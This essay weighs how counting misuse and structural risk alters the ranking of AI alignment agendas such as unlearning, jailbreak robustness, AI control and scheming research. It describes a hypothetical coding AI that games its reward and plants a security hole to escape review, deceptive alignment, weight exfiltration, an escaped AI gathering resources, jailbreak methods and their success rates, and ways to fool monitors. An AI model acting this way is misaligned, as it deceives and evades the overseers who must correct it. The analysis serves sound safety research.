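# How Counting Misuse and Structural Risk Changes the Ranking of AI Alignment Research Agendas

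## Three kinds of AI risk and what it means to rank research agendas

AI alignment research is technical work on making artificial intelligence systems act as their developers intend. It divides into agendas, which are lines of research with a shared method and goal. Some researchers try to remove dangerous knowledge from trained models, some search the inner workings of models for hidden goals, and some build safeguards meant to hold even against a hostile model. Money and skilled people are scarce, so funders and researchers rank the agendas, usually by how much each one lowers the risk from AI systems that pursue goals of their own. But people can also use AI systems to do harm on purpose, and competition among many firms and states can cause harm for which no single actor is to blame. Whether counting these risks would change a ranking depends on how one defines them and what one adds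 up to produce the ranking.

### Misuse, misalignment and structural risk

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how the AI company Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as a system at least as good as the top one per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They sort the dangers into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, according to which actor, if any, has bad intent. Sorting this way, rather than by subject such as cyberattacks or bioweapons, groups dangers that similar defences can address. A cyberattack, for example, may come from a criminal or from the AI system itself, and the two call for quite different defences.

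Misuse risk is the risk that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. The user is the adversary, and the system does what the user wants. An amateur might get a chatbot to explain how to acquire and release a dangerous pathogen. Shah and colleagues expect AI to make misuse worse because it could give many more people the expertise to do severe harm, help them avoid detection, and let one person do work that used to require accomplices.

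In misalignment risk, the AI system is the adversary and knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that writes software from plain-language instructions. Human programmers review its work, and training rewards it for how many of its proposed changes go into use. Its developers want it to learn to write good code, but it learns the goal of getting changes accepted, and for a while nobody can tell the difference. Once the developers trust the system, they give it more permissions and less oversight. It then slips in a change with a security hole that lets it later deploy unreviewed code.

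Shah and colleagues interpret "knowingly" broadly in this definition. They count a harm as misalignment if the system produced it for an "intrinsic reason" that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, and which is therefore present in the system or its training, even if the system could never put it into words. A loan-scoring model that marks down applicants from a minority group meets this definition, and so does a chatbot that flatters its users' opinions. Misalignment in this sense is much wider than scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims from its developers so that it can pursue them later. An agenda that deals only with scheming can therefore remove only part of misalignment risk. That part may still matter most for severe harm. Shah and colleagues are most concerned about deceptive alignment, in which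 a system pursues a long-term goal that it knows its developers do not share and deliberately disempowers people to reach it.

Structural risk is the risk of harm from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, which changing one person or one system would not have prevented. One of Shah and colleagues' examples is a gradual loss of human control as AI systems take over more and more political and economic responsibilities. Suppose that the firms in an industry hand their decisions to AI systems one after another, each because its rivals have done so and now work faster. No user has asked for harm and no system has defied its developer. If one chief executive refused to go along, or one developer retrained its model, the other firms would carry on and the result would be much the same. Incentives and culture drive harm of this kind, and it usually builds up slowly enough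 that people could in principle step in. (Power concentration, the use of AI by a small group to gain or keep control over a state, an economy or the world, is a hard case for the definition, since such a group may act quite deliberately.)

The remaining area, mistakes, has no adversary either. An AI agent that runs a power grid may not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overload the line and cause a blackout that nobody wanted. The agent lacked the information to foresee the blackout, which resulted from a short sequence of its outputs rather than the long history behind a structural harm.

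Google DeepMind's strategy addresses only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. They leave out structural risks because these often need a bespoke response each, and many call for new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply. They note that some of their structural examples may not amount to severe harm, but they do not estimate that structural risk as a whole is the smaller danger. Their scope therefore makes good sense as a company's division of labour, but it gives a funder who can also pay for other kinds of work little reason to set structural risk at zero. Shah and colleagues still think technical work can help with structural risk. They argue that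 if developers can train a model towards any target they choose, regulators will be able to hold models to loosely worded rules.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, divides AI risks differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both unreliable systems and loss of control, so this category combines much of what Google DeepMind separates into mistakes and misalignment. Systemic risks cover labour markets and human autonomy.

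*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses three categories similar to those above, distinguished by who or what is mainly responsible for the harm. But, unlike them, it places competitive races between developers outside the three categories, as an amplifier that makes every other risk more likely and more severe. It also warns that most real cases will mix the categories. Shah and colleagues agree, and give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. For such cases, they recommend applying the defences against both misuse and misalignment.

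### Five research agendas

Unlearning is training that tries to remove dangerous knowledge or skills from a model. Researchers collect examples of what the model should forget, then alter the model until it no longer shows that knowledge, while trying to preserve its other abilities. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) traces most existing work to privacy, where the aim is to delete personal data. Unlearning for safety targets knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, mainly to prevent misuse.

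Jailbreak robustness is the ability of a model and its filters to keep refusing harmful requests when users try to bypass the refusal, for instance by asking the model to play a character without rules. Researchers search for prompts that bypass it, train the model to refuse them, and add classifiers, which are smaller programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* (2025), the theory behind such safeguards is that they can block attacks and catch misuse even if the model itself stays vulnerable.

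AI control is aimed at misalignment risk. It consists of safety measures meant to work even if the AI system tries to subvert them. Researchers limit the model's access and monitor its actions, as a company would with an employee it suspected of sabotage. They test these measures by having a "red team" prompt or retrain the model to attempt harm.

An interpretability audit examines a model's internal workings for hidden goals, knowledge or dispositions, and it too is a response to misalignment. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests which auditing methods work on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to confess it when asked. An AI investigator had to identify each model's behaviour using various tools. Some tools read or alter the model's internal activity, while others only vary the prompts.

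Scheming research is the most direct response to the deceptive part of misalignment. Researchers build test situations in which a model has something to gain by hiding its aims, record what it does, and try training methods that might reduce the behaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) covers both the testing and the training, which OpenAI did with the evaluation organisation Apollo Research. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* includes a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage.

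Two of the five agendas grew out of worries about human attackers and three out of worries about the AI system, but an agenda's origin is at best a rough guide to which risks it affects. Barez and colleagues discuss using unlearning to remove a model's knowledge of its own training and testing, which a misaligned model could exploit. Interpretability work has produced classifiers that can use a model's internal activity to flag users who are trying to misuse it. The red-teaming exercises in AI control extend those that developers already run against misuse.

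### Size of the risk times effect on it

A ranking needs a number, or at least a comparison, for each agenda. The natural one is the harm that some added effort on the agenda would prevent:

V(a) = sum over all counted risks r of S(r) × E(a, r)

Here V(a) is the value of agenda a, and S(r) is the size of risk r, meaning the expected harm from it over a stated period and above a stated severity threshold. E(a, r) is the agenda's effect on that risk, meaning the share of the risk it removes per unit of added effort. The effect is negative if the agenda makes the risk worse, and the agenda then loses value in proportion to the size of that risk. Barez and colleagues warn, for instance, that unlearning can interfere with a model's robustness.

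The closest precedent is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), which invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. Fifty-three researchers responded, each rating the areas they knew. They marked on a five-point scale how far they agreed with two statements about each area. The "importance" statement was that solving the area's core problems and putting the solutions to use would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact. The "tractability" statement was that an additional $10 million or so over two years would bring significant and measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

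This is essentially the same idea, since importance covers what a full solution would be worth and tractability covers how far a fixed sum would go towards one. Evaluations of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, mostly a misuse concern, scored 20.22. Evaluations of deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion, which lean towards misalignment, scored 20.19. Each average comes from three or four raters, so the two areas are effectively tied, and O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as directional.

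The survey does not, however, separate the risks, and adding respondents would not fix this. Its importance statement refers to severe harm from AI in general, so one respondent may have had bioterrorism in mind and another a rogue AI system. The average does not reveal how either would have answered if asked about the other's concern. The formula keeps the risks separate until the last step, so someone who disagrees about the size of one can change that figure and see how the result changes. The ranking also depends on the unit of effort. O'Brien and colleagues found that experts rated some areas as highly important but out of reach for $10 million in two years. These included mechanistic reasoning and eliciting latent knowledge, which both concern a deep understanding of models. A larger or more patient funder could reasonably rank such work higher without changing its view of the risks.

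Sometimes people make the choice of risks earlier, when they list the problems they will score research against. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), for example, matches 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 to the difficulty of keeping an AI system open to correction. Both are misalignment problems, so an agenda that stopped many criminals from misusing AI but helped with neither would get no credit under those two headings.

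What would it take for a wider count to change the order? Take two agendas, A and B, and write M for misalignment and U for misuse. If only misalignment counts, the gap between them is

V(A) − V(B) = S(M) × [E(A, M) − E(B, M)]

and A ranks higher if it has the larger effect on misalignment. The size of the risk affects how wide the gap is but cannot reverse it. Counting misuse adds a second term:

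V(A) − V(B) = S(M) × [E(A, M) − E(B, M)] + S(U) × [E(A, U) − E(B, U)]

If A and B do equally well against misuse, the second bracket is zero and the order stays as it was, however large misuse risk may be. Counting a further risk can change the order only if the agendas differ in their effect on that risk. A difference is necessary, but it is not enough. It must favour the agenda that was behind, and it must outweigh the original gap. Suppose that A does more against misalignment and B more against misuse. Then B overtakes A exactly when

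S(U) / S(M) > [E(A, M) − E(B, M)] / [E(B, U) − E(A, U)]

The left-hand side is the misuse-to-misalignment ratio, which is expected harm from misuse divided by expected harm from misalignment. The right-hand side contains only effects. Two people who agree on the ratio and the effects will therefore agree on the order, even if they disagree greatly about how dangerous AI is.

Structural risk is a third term, and the same rule applies to it. If all five agendas did equally little about structural risk, counting it would not change their order, even if it were the largest of the three risks. It would instead strengthen the case for other kinds of work, such as building institutions, over all five. Counting structural risk can change their order only if some of the agendas reduce or increase it more than others do.

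Much the same holds for competition if, like Grey and Segerie, we treat it as an amplifier. A race that multiplied misuse risk and misalignment risk by the same factor would make every agenda more valuable without changing their ranking. The ranking could change only if the race increased one risk more than the other, or if it altered the agendas' effects, for example because hurried developers left out some safeguards.

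## The case for ranking agendas by misalignment risk alone

Someone who thinks misuse and structural risk are small, or that alignment research can do little about either, can rank agendas solely by how much misalignment risk they remove.

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, comes close to this position. He grades AI companies on their safety practices, and after reviewing their safeguards against customers who want help with biological weapons, he concluded that "misuse via API is relatively unimportant". (An API lets customers use a model that stays on the developer's servers.) He thought misalignment and the theft of model weights were much larger problems, and that companies were much less on track to solve them.

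One of Stein-Perlman's reasons is that misuse as a whole is fairly small next to some other risks. Another is that a developer need only stop its model from adding to what criminals can already do with open-weight, stolen and poorly guarded models, which developers largely know how to do. Greenblatt (2024) likewise argued in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* that companies could manage the worst misuse even if their models stayed vulnerable. Stein-Perlman also expects everyone to notice that misuse is serious before it becomes catastrophic, and companies could then stop offering their models widely.

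Most of these reasons concern how much extra safeguards would achieve, not how large misuse risk is. If a criminal can use an open-weight model instead, even perfect safeguards on one company's servers will prevent little of the harm. In the formula, E(a, U) is small for such safeguards, while S(U) may be large. Stein-Perlman also worries about weight theft, partly because criminals could spread a stolen model and partly because a developer cannot slow down for safety once its rivals have its best system. The first concern is misuse and the second is close to structural risk, so a ranking by misalignment alone is stricter than his own view.

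Ranking agendas by misalignment risk alone fits a common way of choosing research. By 2021, many alignment researchers started with a threat model, a specific story of how AGI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. They then looked for problems in current or future systems that made the story more likely. In the best-known story, an AI system seeks power to achieve a goal its designers never intended. In another, systems pursue easily measured targets until these no longer match what people want. In a third, many people and AI systems fail to cooperate. None of these catastrophes is caused mainly by a human wrongdoer, though the third is plainly structural. Choosing the threat model first keeps research focused, but it also limits in advance which benefits an agenda can get credit for.

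Suppose a researcher ranks agendas against one scenario, in which a power-seeking system hides its goal. The system behaves well in every test because it expects its developers to retrain it otherwise. Scheming research ranks high because it shows when models behave like this and whether training can stop them. AI control ranks high because it limits the damage if training fails. Interpretability audits also rank high because they look for evidence other than behaviour, which the system can fake. Unlearning and jailbreak robustness rank low because they usually target malicious users, who are not part of this scenario.

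Robustness and unlearning would still score above zero. Delaney, Guest and Williams point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) that many plans for overseeing AI systems use one system to check another, and that these plans fail if the system under review can manipulate the checker. Robustness helps prevent this manipulation. Unlearning could also help if it removed a model's knowledge of how people train and oversee it.

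### Severity

The most important argument for this ranking is that an AI takeover may be permanent. A misaligned system that gained control could stop people from ever taking it back. Most disasters that people might cause with AI would leave survivors who could repair the damage and pass better laws.

Misuse may also give more warning than misalignment. A criminal who wants to do enormous damage through cyberattacks or persuasion would probably need to query a model many times, and the developer could notice and cut off access. An escaped AI system could spend many months earning money, recruiting followers and training them in laboratory work. It might be running in data centres nobody could find by the time anyone understood what it was doing.

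We can make the argument more precise. Let p(r) be the probability of a catastrophe from risk r, and q(r) the probability that such a catastrophe is irreversible. If losing humanity's whole future is far worse than any loss from which people can recover, then approximately

S(U) / S(M) = [p(U) × q(U)] / [p(M) × q(M)]

To take invented figures, suppose that a misuse catastrophe is five times as likely as an AI takeover, but that only 1 in 100 misuse catastrophes would be irreversible, compared with 1 in 2 takeovers. Misuse would then count for a tenth as much as misalignment (5 × 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.1). But if 1 in 10 misuse catastrophes were irreversible, the two risks would count equally. The argument therefore depends heavily on how likely a misuse catastrophe is to be irreversible, a small probability that nobody can measure well.

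The argument also depends on how much weight one gives to people who do not yet exist. If only people now alive count, a pandemic that killed nine tenths of humanity would be nearly as bad as extinction, and whether the survivors could rebuild would matter much less. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, regard the risks from both misalignment and misuse as severe.

Engineered pandemics are the obvious candidate for misuse from which humanity could not recover. Our survival of every natural pandemic may be a poor guide to whether we would survive an engineered one. A specialist in AI and biology whom Wiblin interviewed for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours argues that people can engineer agents far worse than any nature has produced, and that AI could increase the maximum harm that even state weapons programmes could cause. But making a weapon takes physical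 trial and error as well as knowledge, and few competent people want to kill as many others as possible. A disease would also have to reach very isolated groups to kill everyone, though permanent collapse would not require that.

Someone who is sceptical about engineered pandemics should lower their estimates of the risk from both bioterrorism and AI takeover, though probably not by the same amount. If failed experiments and missing equipment would stop a capable terrorist, they would also hinder a misaligned system that wanted a bioweapon. They might hinder the system less, because it could keep trying for longer and direct many people at once. It also might not need a weapon if it could ally itself with a state or set up its own AI company.

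A permanent dictatorship is a harder case for the severity argument. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and have never been able to watch everyone. A ruler could remove both limits by using AI systems for enforcement and surveillance. The resulting regime might last as long as a misaligned system's rule, even though its AI systems obeyed the ruler.

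This weakens the case for counting only misalignment, but it does little to support work on unlearning or jailbreak robustness. A ruler who controls the model can have its refusals trained away, and removing its knowledge of pathogens would not stop it from tracking dissidents. Refusals might still slow down a lone executive who needed colleagues' approval to use an unrestricted version. If the developer's leaders planned the takeover together, it would not be misuse as defined here, because the system would be doing what its developer intended. A ranking by misalignment alone would also ignore that outcome. Anyone who cares most about permanence has reason to count every irreversible outcome, whatever its cause.

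### Neglect

A separate argument is about how much one more researcher or grant would add. A company whose chatbot helps a terrorist can expect lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers, so it has good reason to pay for safeguards whether or not anyone outside helps. If a charity pays ten people to work on jailbreak robustness and companies respond by hiring six fewer, the charity's money adds only four people to that work.

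Commercial motives may do less about misalignment, because a system that hides its aims would look like a product that works. On his blog, Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky describes scenarios in which companies test their systems, because they need a certain level of safety to sell them, and react to early problems as they arise. In these scenarios, this is not enough, because an AI system's safety is hard to measure and companies have strong incentives to race ahead.

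Companies have acted on severe risks without waiting for charities. The evaluation organisation METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published policies for evaluating severe risks and limiting them with security measures and deployment safeguards. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* (2026) describes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as going further by declining to release Claude Mythos Preview broadly.

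The most detailed evidence on research is now two years old. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They assigned each paper to one area. They also considered whether reputation, regulation or the usefulness of the results gave companies a reason to work on each area, and predicted how company effort would change.

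| Research area | Papers | Share | Predicted company effort |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | Unlikely to fall much |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | Unlikely to fall much |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | Unlikely to fall much |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Unlikely to fall much |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Some increase |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Some increase |
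| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | No strong increase in incentives |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% | Some increase |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% | No strong increase in incentives |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | No strong increase in incentives |
| Control of untrusted AI systems | 0 | 0% | Some increase |

The figures for robustness support the neglect argument, and they probably understate company effort. Delaney and colleagues note that companies may keep such research secret so that attackers cannot learn from it. Robust systems are also easier to sell for high-stakes work such as surgery. The case of unlearning is less clear, because companies had published only two papers on it but had reasons to do more. Unlearning could help them comply with European privacy law and persuade regulators that a model lacked dangerous expertise.

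Research on misalignment was more mixed than the neglect argument would lead one to expect. The area closest to scheming research is probably model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately build with a dangerous trait in order to study it. It had one paper. Delaney and colleagues thought companies might avoid this work because news of a deceptive model could alarm the public, and because a company that knew of a danger would be easier to sue for negligence. But mechanistic interpretability, which tries to turn a model's internal numbers into concepts that people can understand, was the second-largest area. Anthropic had written most of those papers. If neglect alone set the order, unlearning would have ranked above interpretability, which is the opposite of what the misalignment-only view recommends. (Audits for hidden goals are only one part of interpretability,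 so they may have been more neglected than the whole.)

Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on AI control. They knew of only one paper presented as control research, and it came from outside the three companies. But they found no particular reason why control should conflict with company incentives, and they expected companies to take it up if outsiders showed that it was promising. They also expected more company research on power-seeking once AI systems began to show it. OpenAI's 2025 work with Apollo Research on detecting and reducing scheming suggests that companies have since moved in this direction, so an agenda that was neglected in 2024 may not be neglected now.

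*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a later count, covers the whole field instead of three companies. It lists 6 papers on evaluations for weapons of mass destruction, 13 on evaluations of autonomy, and 11 on situational awareness and self-awareness. It also lists 18 outputs on unlearning. Its compilers call the review shallow because they were not specialists in most areas and spent only about two hours on each entry. Researchers may also withhold some work on weapons for safety reasons. Still, there is little sign in these counts that misuse work was crowding out everything else. If researchers leave misuse to companies, work that the companies don't do may not get done at all.

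Companies may also leave a good deal undone. Stein-Perlman compared four of them in August 2025 and thought that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had given decent evidence for their safeguards against biological misuse. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its own. xAI said it filtered requests related to chemical weapons, but its model did not refuse direct requests about making the nerve agent sarin. He allowed that this might have been intentional. The four companies' protections differed greatly even though they faced broadly similar commercial pressures.

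Company policies can also give way under those pressures. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a pattern in which companies seem to abandon commitments that conflict with releasing a model. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and classed it as highly capable in cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, that classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's own policy. This example fits the claim that companies neglect misalignment, but given the wider pattern, we can't safely assume that they will take care of misuse.

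Commercial motives alone also provide too little protection against both misuse and misalignment, because a company can lose at most what it owns, while a catastrophe could harm the rest of the world far more. Outsiders can still contribute where companies already do a lot of research. Delaney and colleagues recommend outside funding for safety evaluations however much companies spend on them, because a company has a motive to design tests that its own models will pass.

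The neglect argument works best as a reason to look closely at each project. Another jailbreak defence for a leading company's chatbot may well replace work the company would have done anyway, whereas an independent test of that defence probably would not. The size of the field also matters, because adding researchers to the most promising agendas eventually achieves little. A project that does not deserve one of a dozen researchers may therefore deserve several hundred in a field of ten thousand.

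### Specialisation

Few people other than alignment researchers know much about how training shapes a model's behaviour. Preventing misuse also requires biologists, police and network-security engineers, and structural risk requires economists, lawyers and diplomats. An alignment researcher might therefore do more good by continuing to work on misalignment, even if another risk were larger.

This is a good reason for an interpretability researcher not to retrain as a public-health official, but a poor reason to rank unlearning and jailbreak robustness low, because both are largely machine-learning research. One unlearning method that Delaney and colleagues describe finds a model's internal representations of dangerous concepts and disrupts them, which takes much the same skills as interpretability. A researcher who studies scheming would also find much of the work on jailbreak robustness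 familiar. In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo even suggests dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment, partly because much of the technical work on the two is analogous.

Alignment researchers need help with some of this work. For example, a biologist will usually be better at deciding which biological knowledge a model should forget. But a funder can pay for a biologist and a machine-learning researcher to work together, so the specialisation argument is much stronger as advice to one person choosing a career than as a way for a funder to rank agendas. Even among researchers, the right specialism depends on where they work. Delaney and colleagues suggest that universities may be especially well suited to mechanistic interpretability, which does not need the largest models and produces publishable results.

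Structural risk fits the argument better, since so much of the response to it consists of laws, norms and institutions, but some of the response is technical. Multi-agent safety research studies what happens when many AI systems interact, including whether they might secretly cooperate against the people who use one system to oversee another. Interactions among simpler programs have already caused harm. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms reacting to one another helped to wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market for a short time. Someone trained in machine learning and game theory could study such failures, and companies have little reputational reason to fund that work, because it is often unclear whose system was to blame. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on multi-agent safety and did not expect the incentives to improve much, although they noted that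 Google DeepMind had done related work outside their sample. A researcher who took both neglect and specialisation seriously might therefore well choose to work on structural risk.

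## The case for counting misuse

Misuse is worth counting if the risk is large enough, and alignment research could reduce it enough, that a ranking without it would neglect valuable work. It does not have to be the largest risk from AI. O'Gara (2023) made this case for one agenda in *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working properly when someone designs inputs to make it fail, and jailbreak robustness is one form of it. Alignment researchers had mostly discussed it as a way to make AI systems better at overseeing other AI systems. O'Gara argued that it could also stop people from using AI to cause a catastrophe.

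### From catastrophic misuse to robustness research

The argument starts with the claim that misuse could be catastrophic. O'Gara mentions cyberattacks and mass manipulation but finds biological terrorism the most convincing case. In Kevin Esvelt's class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students jailbroke chatbots and within an hour had the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and advice on obtaining them. O'Gara admits that the models of 2023 lacked key information and might be no more useful to a terrorist than a textbook or a search engine. He relies instead on a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who told the US Congress that AI systems might well supply the missing steps in two to three years.

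That time has nearly run out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that several developers' tests no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse. This is weaker evidence than a demonstrated danger, but it means the premise no longer depends on a forecast alone.

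Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but O'Gara argues that users can get round these refusals. In the tests he cites, text strings optimised by computer to cause misbehaviour worked on GPT-4 in 46.9 per cent of attempts and on Claude 2 in 2.1 per cent. When attackers instead got the models to adopt another persona, GPT-4 gave harmful answers 42.5 per cent of the time and Claude 2 did so 61 per cent of the time. How well a model resists one kind of attack may therefore be a poor guide to how well it resists another.

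O'Gara does not expect an easy solution. Researchers had published thousands of papers on adversarial robustness over a decade, and Nicholas Carlini, a leading specialist, estimated that 90 per cent of the published defences were roughly useless. Even the most robust image classifiers failed on 3 out of 10 inputs in a simple test that limited the attacker's changes. This suggests the problem will not go away by itself, but it also weakens the case for working on it, because if thousands of papers achieved so little, one more grant may not achieve much either. E(a, U) would then be small.

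He answers that much of the earlier research made unrealistic assumptions, often that an attacker could make only small changes to an image and that a defender could only improve the classifier. A company that runs a chatbot can also watch for suspicious users and ban them. An imperfect defence may still stop most attackers, who could copy a published jailbreak but not invent a new one. Later experience partly supports this. Casper and Mindermann describe a competition that found more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 AI products, but they also report that developers have made their safeguards much harder to break.

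Robustness would also strengthen the AI models that companies use to review a chatbot's answers and block the harmful ones. Without it, an attacker can ask the chatbot to include text in its answer that fools the reviewing model. Robustness also protects AI overseers from misaligned systems, so the research can count as reducing both misuse and misalignment risk, although O'Gara bases his argument on misuse.

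He also explicitly assumes that closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, will have more dangerous abilities than open-weight models, and that malicious people will be able to use the closed models. Refusals give little protection in an open-weight model, because anyone can train them away. Casper and Mindermann put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. If that gap persists, even a perfect defence against jailbreaks would keep a dangerous ability from criminals for only about that long. The delay would be most useful if other people took advantage of it, for example by repairing vulnerable software.

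### How much robustness companies need

Greenblatt replied in the comments that he agreed with almost all of this, but that it underestimated other defences. In his plan for preventing biological attacks, he assumed that a terrorist would need hundreds or even thousands of answers from a model. The company would remove biology from its main model's training data and offer a separate biology model only to customers who proved their identity. Several AI monitors would check the questions, and human experts would read the most suspicious ones. The company would ban anyone the experts caught and report them to the FBI. Users would not learn which questions had raised suspicion until it was too late, so they could not refine a jailbreak by trial and error.

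The monitors in this plan can be quite poor. Suppose that an attack takes 100 questions and that the company has only a 5 per cent chance of catching each one. The chance of catching at least one is then

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994

or 99.4 per cent. Greenblatt assumed that experts could afford to read 1 question in every 1,000.

But the calculation treats the 100 questions as independent. If an attacker finds a disguise that fools all the monitors, it will probably fool them every time, so asking more questions will add little risk. The number of attackers also matters. With 200, the chance that at least one gets through is about 70 per cent, even if the questions are independent. Greenblatt recognised this second problem and proposed that once more than three users were under FBI investigation, the company should either close the service or pay for enough extra review to cut the chance of failure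 to a fifth.

He was less demanding about cybercrime, where he expected AI mainly to make hackers' work cheaper. A company might keep the damage below $100 million even if it let through as many as 100,000 criminal requests, whereas in biology a few hundred could be too many.

O'Gara answered that the plan still relied on automated monitors, and that it would cost more or work less well if attackers could fool them. He calculated that having people check everything instead would take $6.25 a month from the $20 subscription of a customer who asked ten questions a day, assuming 15 seconds per question and a wage of $5 an hour. He accepted that the models of the time could probably meet Greenblatt's standard for monitors, but noted that nobody had publicly built or tested such a system and that attacks might improve. The two disagreed mainly about how much further robustness research would add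 to defences that companies could already build.

O'Gara thought robustness should make up no more than 5 or 10 per cent of the research by people who focus on AI safety. In Delaney and colleagues' count, it already accounted for 13 per cent of the safety papers from three leading companies. Those companies are only part of the field, but if the same limit applied to them, their next researcher should work on something other than robustness.

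The exchange was mostly about models that customers use through a company's servers. O'Gara pointed out that Greenblatt's doubts about misuse work did not address stolen model weights. Greenblatt agreed and thought preventing theft was very useful. Counting theft raises the estimate of misuse risk and strengthens the case for computer security. It may also strengthen the case for unlearning, if a thief cannot easily restore the removed knowledge. It does not strengthen the case for jailbreak robustness, because a thief can train the model to stop refusing.

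### Research plans that cover both risks

Alignment researchers had discussed malicious people before 2023. In 2022, Dan Hendrycks co-wrote a post in the Pragmatic AI Safety sequence that rated research areas from one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Adversarial robustness got three dots for importance, one for neglectedness and two for tractability. The post's main concern was that one AI system might exploit weaknesses in another that scored or monitored it. The post discussed malicious users under anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs and behaviour. It discussed hijacked AI systems under cyberdefence, because aligning a system achieves little if someone can hack and misalign it. Cyberdefence got two dots for importance and three each for neglectedness and tractability.

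Like Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) now plans for both misuse and misalignment. *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* divides AISI's technical research between misuse and loss of control. Casper and Mindermann arrange their priorities by policy area, and several of these areas concern misuse. They define loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. This differs slightly from misalignment because it includes cases in which people gradually hand over control.

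| Source | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Safeguards on hosted models, such as refusal training, real-time monitors and access for vetted users; defences against outsiders who poison training data, hide instructions in a model's inputs or tamper with its weights; ways to limit misuse of open-weight models | AI control, including realistic tests, groups of monitors and human audits; alignment, including oversight of work that people cannot easily judge, interpretability and better evaluations |
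| Casper and Mindermann | For cyberattacks, harder tests of models' abilities, tools for defenders, faster repairs and monitoring of groups of AI agents; for biology and chemistry, uplift studies, filters on training data, unlearning that resists retraining and screening of DNA orders; for open-weight models, tests after deliberate retraining for harm | Tests that work even when a model recognises them; assessment of abilities that undermine control; checks on AI systems that supervise others; honest and readable records of models' reasoning; measures of how far AI has automated AI research |

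AISI argues for treating the two risks separately because designers do not build misuse safeguards to withstand a misaligned system trying to subvert them. A filter may catch a customer who asks for a nerve agent but miss an AI that hides a security hole in the ordinary-looking code it writes. If so, success against misuse is not enough to show success against misalignment.

Neither AISI nor Casper and Mindermann quantify one risk relative to the other, so their plans support counting misuse but do not show how much weight it should get. A government also has to protect the public from criminals now, so it would probably pay for work on misuse even if it thought an AI takeover was the greater danger.

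### Which agendas move up

Jailbreak robustness and unlearning rise most in the ranking when misuse counts. Robustness makes it harder to misuse a model that stays on the developer's servers. Unlearning might also reduce the misuse of open-weight and stolen models, whose refusals are easy to remove.

Interpretability audits may gain a little from counting misuse. Someone could plant a hidden behaviour in a model by poisoning its training data, and Hendrycks thought that tools for understanding models' inner workings might detect this. In principle, an audit could find such behaviour whether it was planted or arose by accident. AI control may gain something too, because Casper and Mindermann want to monitor groups of AI agents for coordinated misuse, which could require similar tools. Scheming research probably gains least, since a model can openly help a criminal without scheming. But if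 a model hid its knowledge of biology during testing, its developer might leave out safeguards against misuse.

Counting misuse may favour work outside these five agendas even more. Of Casper and Mindermann's priorities for cyber and biological misuse, only tamper-resistant unlearning clearly matches one of the five. Jailbreak robustness is on neither list, although they call for more research on it elsewhere. Most of the other items concern testing, computer security or society's ability to withstand attacks. They also excluded policy research, and including it would probably make the lists even less favourable to the five agendas.

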